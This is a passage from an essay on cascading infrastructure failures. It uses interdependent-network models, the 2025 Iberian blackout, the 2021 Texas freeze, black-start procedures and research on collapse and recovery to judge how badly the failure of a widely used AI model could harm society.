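This equation has a solution above zero only if *p* is at least 2.4554/*k*. For a single isolated network, the threshold is only 1/*k*. The table shows the equations' results when nodes have four links on average.

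| Nodes that fail at the start | Still working at the end, one network alone | Still working at the end, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0 |

With one more percentage point of initial damage, the paired networks drop from 37% to zero. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes the same contrast between an isolated network, which declines continuously, and interdependent networks, which can collapse abruptly.

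The collapse slows before speeding up again, so people watching it could easily think it was ending. If 40% of nodes fail at the start, 53% of all nodes still work after the next round of losses, then 43%, 39% and 36%. By the eighth round, losses slow to about 1.4 percentage points per round. They then grow again, and the last nodes fail in the fifteenth round.

Extra connections may not protect a service that depends on a poorly connected one. In a single network, a few highly connected hubs make random failures less harmful. Buldyrev and colleagues found that such hubs make random failures more harmful in paired networks with the same average number of links, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. For example, a large hospital with five suppliers can still close if the one small pumping station it depends on fails.

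The model leaves out almost everything people do in an emergency. It includes no stockpiles, and failed nodes are never repaired. Nodes can't work at reduced capacity or find new partners. Its rounds have no set length, so one could represent a second or a month. The model also counts any group of nodes outside the main cluster as failed, though a hospital with its own generator can treat patients for days after losing the grid.

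The follow-up paper, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), extends the analysis to networks that only partly depend on each other. In related work that year, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed that if enough nodes can function without a partner, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. Generators, warehouse stocks and staff who can work by hand give real services some of that independence, at least until these run out.

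An AI model used in both networks would make the initial failure larger. A storm might disable 5% of the nodes in one network, while a shared fault could disable a large share of both within a minute. The exact share would matter far less than whether it exceeded the threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is for a real city.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and mainland Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by the association of Europe's grid operators (ENTSO-E), summarizes the findings of a panel of 49 experts. The panel, which published its final report in March 2026, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors that let the voltage rise too fast.

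Power plants disconnect themselves when the voltage gets so high that it could damage their equipment. Many of the Spanish plants had been absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage. Each plant that disconnected therefore pushed the voltage up further for the rest.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides for the panel's press briefing, shows how little time there was to respond. Plants supplying 355 megawatts (MW) disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW a second after that. Spain was using 25,638 MW, according to the trade site Digital Substation, so the three losses came to about 8% of demand. At 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected too.

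Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch it on by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected when the cascade began. Many solar and wind plants couldn't adjust to the voltage, and some conventional plants hadn't absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required. The automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when there is too little power but couldn't stop a rise in voltage.

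Recovery took less than a day. By 15:30, engineers had eight separate islands of working grid in Spain, the trade publication Power Peak Digest reports. They restored the Portuguese transmission grid at 00:22 and the Spanish one at 04:00. Local networks took longer to reconnect, so about 99% of Spanish demand was met by 07:00 and all of it by 11:00.

France and Morocco helped a great deal in restoring power to Spain and Portugal. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the EU's energy regulator, attributes the recovery to hydroelectric plants and the links to those two countries. FAU (2025), a report from a German university, gives the same account based on the grid operators' first statements. France could help because its grid had disconnected from Spain's in time, so only a small area near the border briefly lost power.

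Officials reported eight deaths in the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout, seven of them in Spain. Four involved fires or carbon monoxide from improvised lighting, heating or power. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) compared all deaths with the number expected without the blackout and estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days (95% credible interval 28 to 300). The rise was clearest among women aged 85 or over. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

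Over the whole week, the Spanish estimate fell to 72 additional deaths, with an interval from 202 fewer deaths to 319 more. The estimate may have fallen because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because the later days added noise. The weather was mild, so few people were at risk from cold or heat.

### Texas in February 2021

The weather was much worse in Texas, where an Arctic front froze power plants and gas wells in mid-February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and temperatures stayed below freezing for over six days. At least 210 people died, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets US grid standards (NERC). Most of the deaths were connected to the power cuts, from causes such as hypothermia and carbon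 monoxide poisoning.

The whole Texas grid came close to collapse on 15 February. American grids run at 60 hertz, and the frequency falls when plants supply less power than customers use. At 1:51 a.m. it dropped below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on many generators, and it stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for the full nine minutes, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have gone down.

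Operators at ERCOT, which runs the grid, kept it from collapsing by cutting off customers faster than power plants were failing. By 2 a.m. they had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW, and that evening the total reached 20,000 MW. The emergency cuts lasted nearly three days.

Those cuts also reduced the gas supply. Many Texas power plants burn gas, and many gas wells and processing plants run on electricity. Most of the gas facilities the investigators surveyed had no protection from planned power cuts, because nobody had listed them as critical. Cutting off customers to save the grid therefore helped to deprive power stations of fuel, much as failures pass back and forth in Buldyrev's model. FERC and NERC couldn't say how much gas was lost this way. The cold caused more of the loss, but a good list of critical facilities might have prevented part of it.

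The same storm also shows how much help from neighbouring grids can matter. Texas could import little more than 1,000 MW, while an average of 34,000 MW of its own generation was out for over two days. The two grid regions to its north and east also lost a lot of generation, but one of them imported nearly 13,000 MW from warmer regions farther east and passed some of it on. Together they cut off at most 3,418 MW of demand, for a few hours at a time.

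Texas had about one recorded death for every 21,000 people who lost power. At that rate, a power cut that hit all 8.2 billion people in the world would kill about 380,000. The death rate would have to be about 26 times as high to reach the 10 million deaths that would count as a global catastrophe. But this comparison leaves out what would happen in a second or third week, when generator fuel, medicines and food would run out and no region could send help.

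### Restarting a grid without outside power

If the Texas grid had collapsed, engineers would have needed a black start, the procedure for restarting a grid without outside power. Most large power stations can't start by themselves because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity, so a black start begins with a few small plants that can start without outside electricity.

1. A hydroelectric plant, or a turbine with its own battery or diesel engine, starts up alone.
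2. It sends power along a cleared line to a larger station, which uses the power to start.
3. Engineers reconnect customers in small blocks. Too many at once would pull the frequency down and stop the plants again.
4. The working area grows into an island, and other islands grow elsewhere.
5. When two islands run at the same frequency and in step with each other, engineers join them.

Restarting a grid is much easier with a working neighbour, because engineers can draw power across the border instead of first starting plants without outside power. Spain and Portugal had this help, but some of their first attempts still failed, and some plants that were meant to start alone didn't, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

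Texas would have had to restart its grid in freezing weather, short of gas and with little power from outside. NBC DFW reported that investigators thought the state's few links to other grids could be a problem in a black start. The investigators recommended studying new links and whether black-start plants would work in the cold, according to Mondaq's *FERC and NERC Issue Critical Report on February 2021 Freeze*. ERCOT officials said shortly after the storm that a total collapse could have left Texas without power for months. Nobody has tested that estimate, and the Iberian recovery shows that a restart can be much faster in good conditions.

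The failure of a widely used AI model might not cause a blackout. It would be much more dangerous if grid operators needed the model to plan a black start (restarting the grid after a total blackout), because that would create another circular dependency. It would be sensible to keep AI out of the procedure, or at least to practise the procedure without it.

### A world without electricity or industry

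David Denkenberger, an engineer who founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, has studied what would happen if electricity failed worldwide for a long time. He has mainly considered outages caused by extreme solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and coordinated cyberattacks. In such an outage, most factories would stop, and farmers would run out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides.

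*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much food farmers could still grow, using a statistical model that relates today's yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat to the use of machinery, fertiliser and pesticides. Depending on the crop, yields would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, if the remaining stocks were carefully rationed, and by 35% to 48% once those stocks ran out. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia would lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer industrial products.

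Losing 40% of the harvest wouldn't necessarily starve 40% of people. *Redefining agricultural yields* (Cassidy et al., 2013) found that people eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories directly. Most of the rest feeds animals, and some becomes biofuel. In principle, the surviving 60% of the harvest could supply as many calories as people now eat directly from crops, if it reached them.

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) are similarly hopeful in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*. They think people could live on stored food until the next harvest and then farm with hand tools and animals, planting crops that produce more calories per hectare. This would take a great deal of cooperation. Millions of people would have to learn farm work within months, and others would have to move grain to cities with little fuel.

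Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) also concluded that preparing for such a disaster would probably do more for humanity's long-term future than research on AI safety, at least for the first money spent. But the inputs that matter most to this conclusion, such as the chance that civilisation would never recover, are guesses from one of the researchers and from a poll at a conference on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good).

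It is also doubtful that electricity would be lost everywhere for a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body that works mainly for power companies, concluded in 2019 that one high-altitude nuclear explosion would probably black out a region of the United States rather than the whole country. An accidental AI failure is even less likely to cause such a loss, because power stations ran for a century without AI and their equipment would still be there. Research that assumes such a loss is more useful as a guide to the worst case, in which an AI failure starts a worldwide blackout that people can't end.

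### Whether civilisation would recover

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that even a very deadly disaster might not end civilisation. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and European societies survived. A permanent collapse would also have to reach every region, because civilisation could spread again from any place that escaped. Farming and cities developed independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would have advantages the first farmers lacked, such as better crops, books, and metal salvaged from ruins.

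Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considered extreme cases of collapse in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. In the mildest, half the world's people die, without major damage to infrastructure or the climate. In the worst, 99.99% die and both kinds of damage occur, leaving about 800,000 people. Even then, she thinks extinction within a generation would be unlikely, partly because the survivors would be few enough to live on the large stocks left behind while they learned to produce their own food.

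Rodriguez's mildest case is the closest to an AI failure, although there are few ways a broken model could cause four billion deaths. But she asks whether humans would survive, and surviving is easier than rebuilding an industrial society. The philosopher William MacAskill is more worried about rebuilding. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he points out that survivors might need easily reached coal to industrialise again, and that past generations have already burned much of it.

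This reasoning relies on history that may not apply. Medieval Europeans mostly grew their own food, while billions of people now live in cities that need daily deliveries. But a world recovering from a failed AI model would start with its mines, factories and power stations intact, a far better position than in Ord's or Rodriguez's worst cases.

### Damage that a working model wouldn't undo

The most direct result is death, which could follow any long gap in food, water, heating or care and cannot be reversed. A society could also fail only if the deaths were extraordinarily numerous or fell on people whose work nobody else could do.

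Destroyed equipment could keep services down for years. US power companies waited about 120 weeks on average for a large transformer in 2024, according to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council. Software can break machines. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a diesel generator within minutes by making its circuit breakers open and close at the wrong moments. An AI agent controlling similar equipment could conceivably do this by mistake. A power cut can also damage some factories. An aluminium smelter in Portland, Australia, lost power for about five hours in December 2016, and metal hardened in its production line, which took months to restore.

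However, separate protective devices make widespread damage unlikely. The generators that such devices disconnected in Spain helped cause the blackout, but they were in good enough condition to restart that night. To cause widespread damage, an AI fault would have to get past these devices at thousands of sites. A company could make this more likely by letting the same model set or override them.

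Knowledge in books would survive a model failure, but some skills exist only in people's heads. In the 2000s, the US government found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and most of the people who had made Fogbank in the 1980s had left. The knowledge had been lost long before anyone noticed. Engineers eventually worked out how to make it again, but the effort cost $69 million and delayed a warhead programme by at least a year. Likewise, if an AI model took over a trade for 20 years and then failed, people would discover that they had already lost the skills, and they would need time, teachers and spare food to relearn them.

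Political breakdown is the most plausible way the harm could outlast the repair. Engineers can load a saved copy of a model in an hour, but a police force that has gone unpaid for months doesn't return to work as soon as the payroll system is restored. Severe shortages could bring down an already weak government, and forming a new one can take decades. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and the country didn't have another permanent one until 2012.

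The Somali state, though, collapsed because of civil war rather than a software failure. Sociologists who study disasters, such as Enrico Quarantelli, have found that looting and panic are usually rarer than people expect, and that neighbours tend to help one another. Most of the disasters they studied ended within weeks, and outside help was coming, so people may behave worse in a long worldwide failure. But a lasting catastrophe would require governments to fail in most of the world, including in countries that had barely used the model and could still send food.
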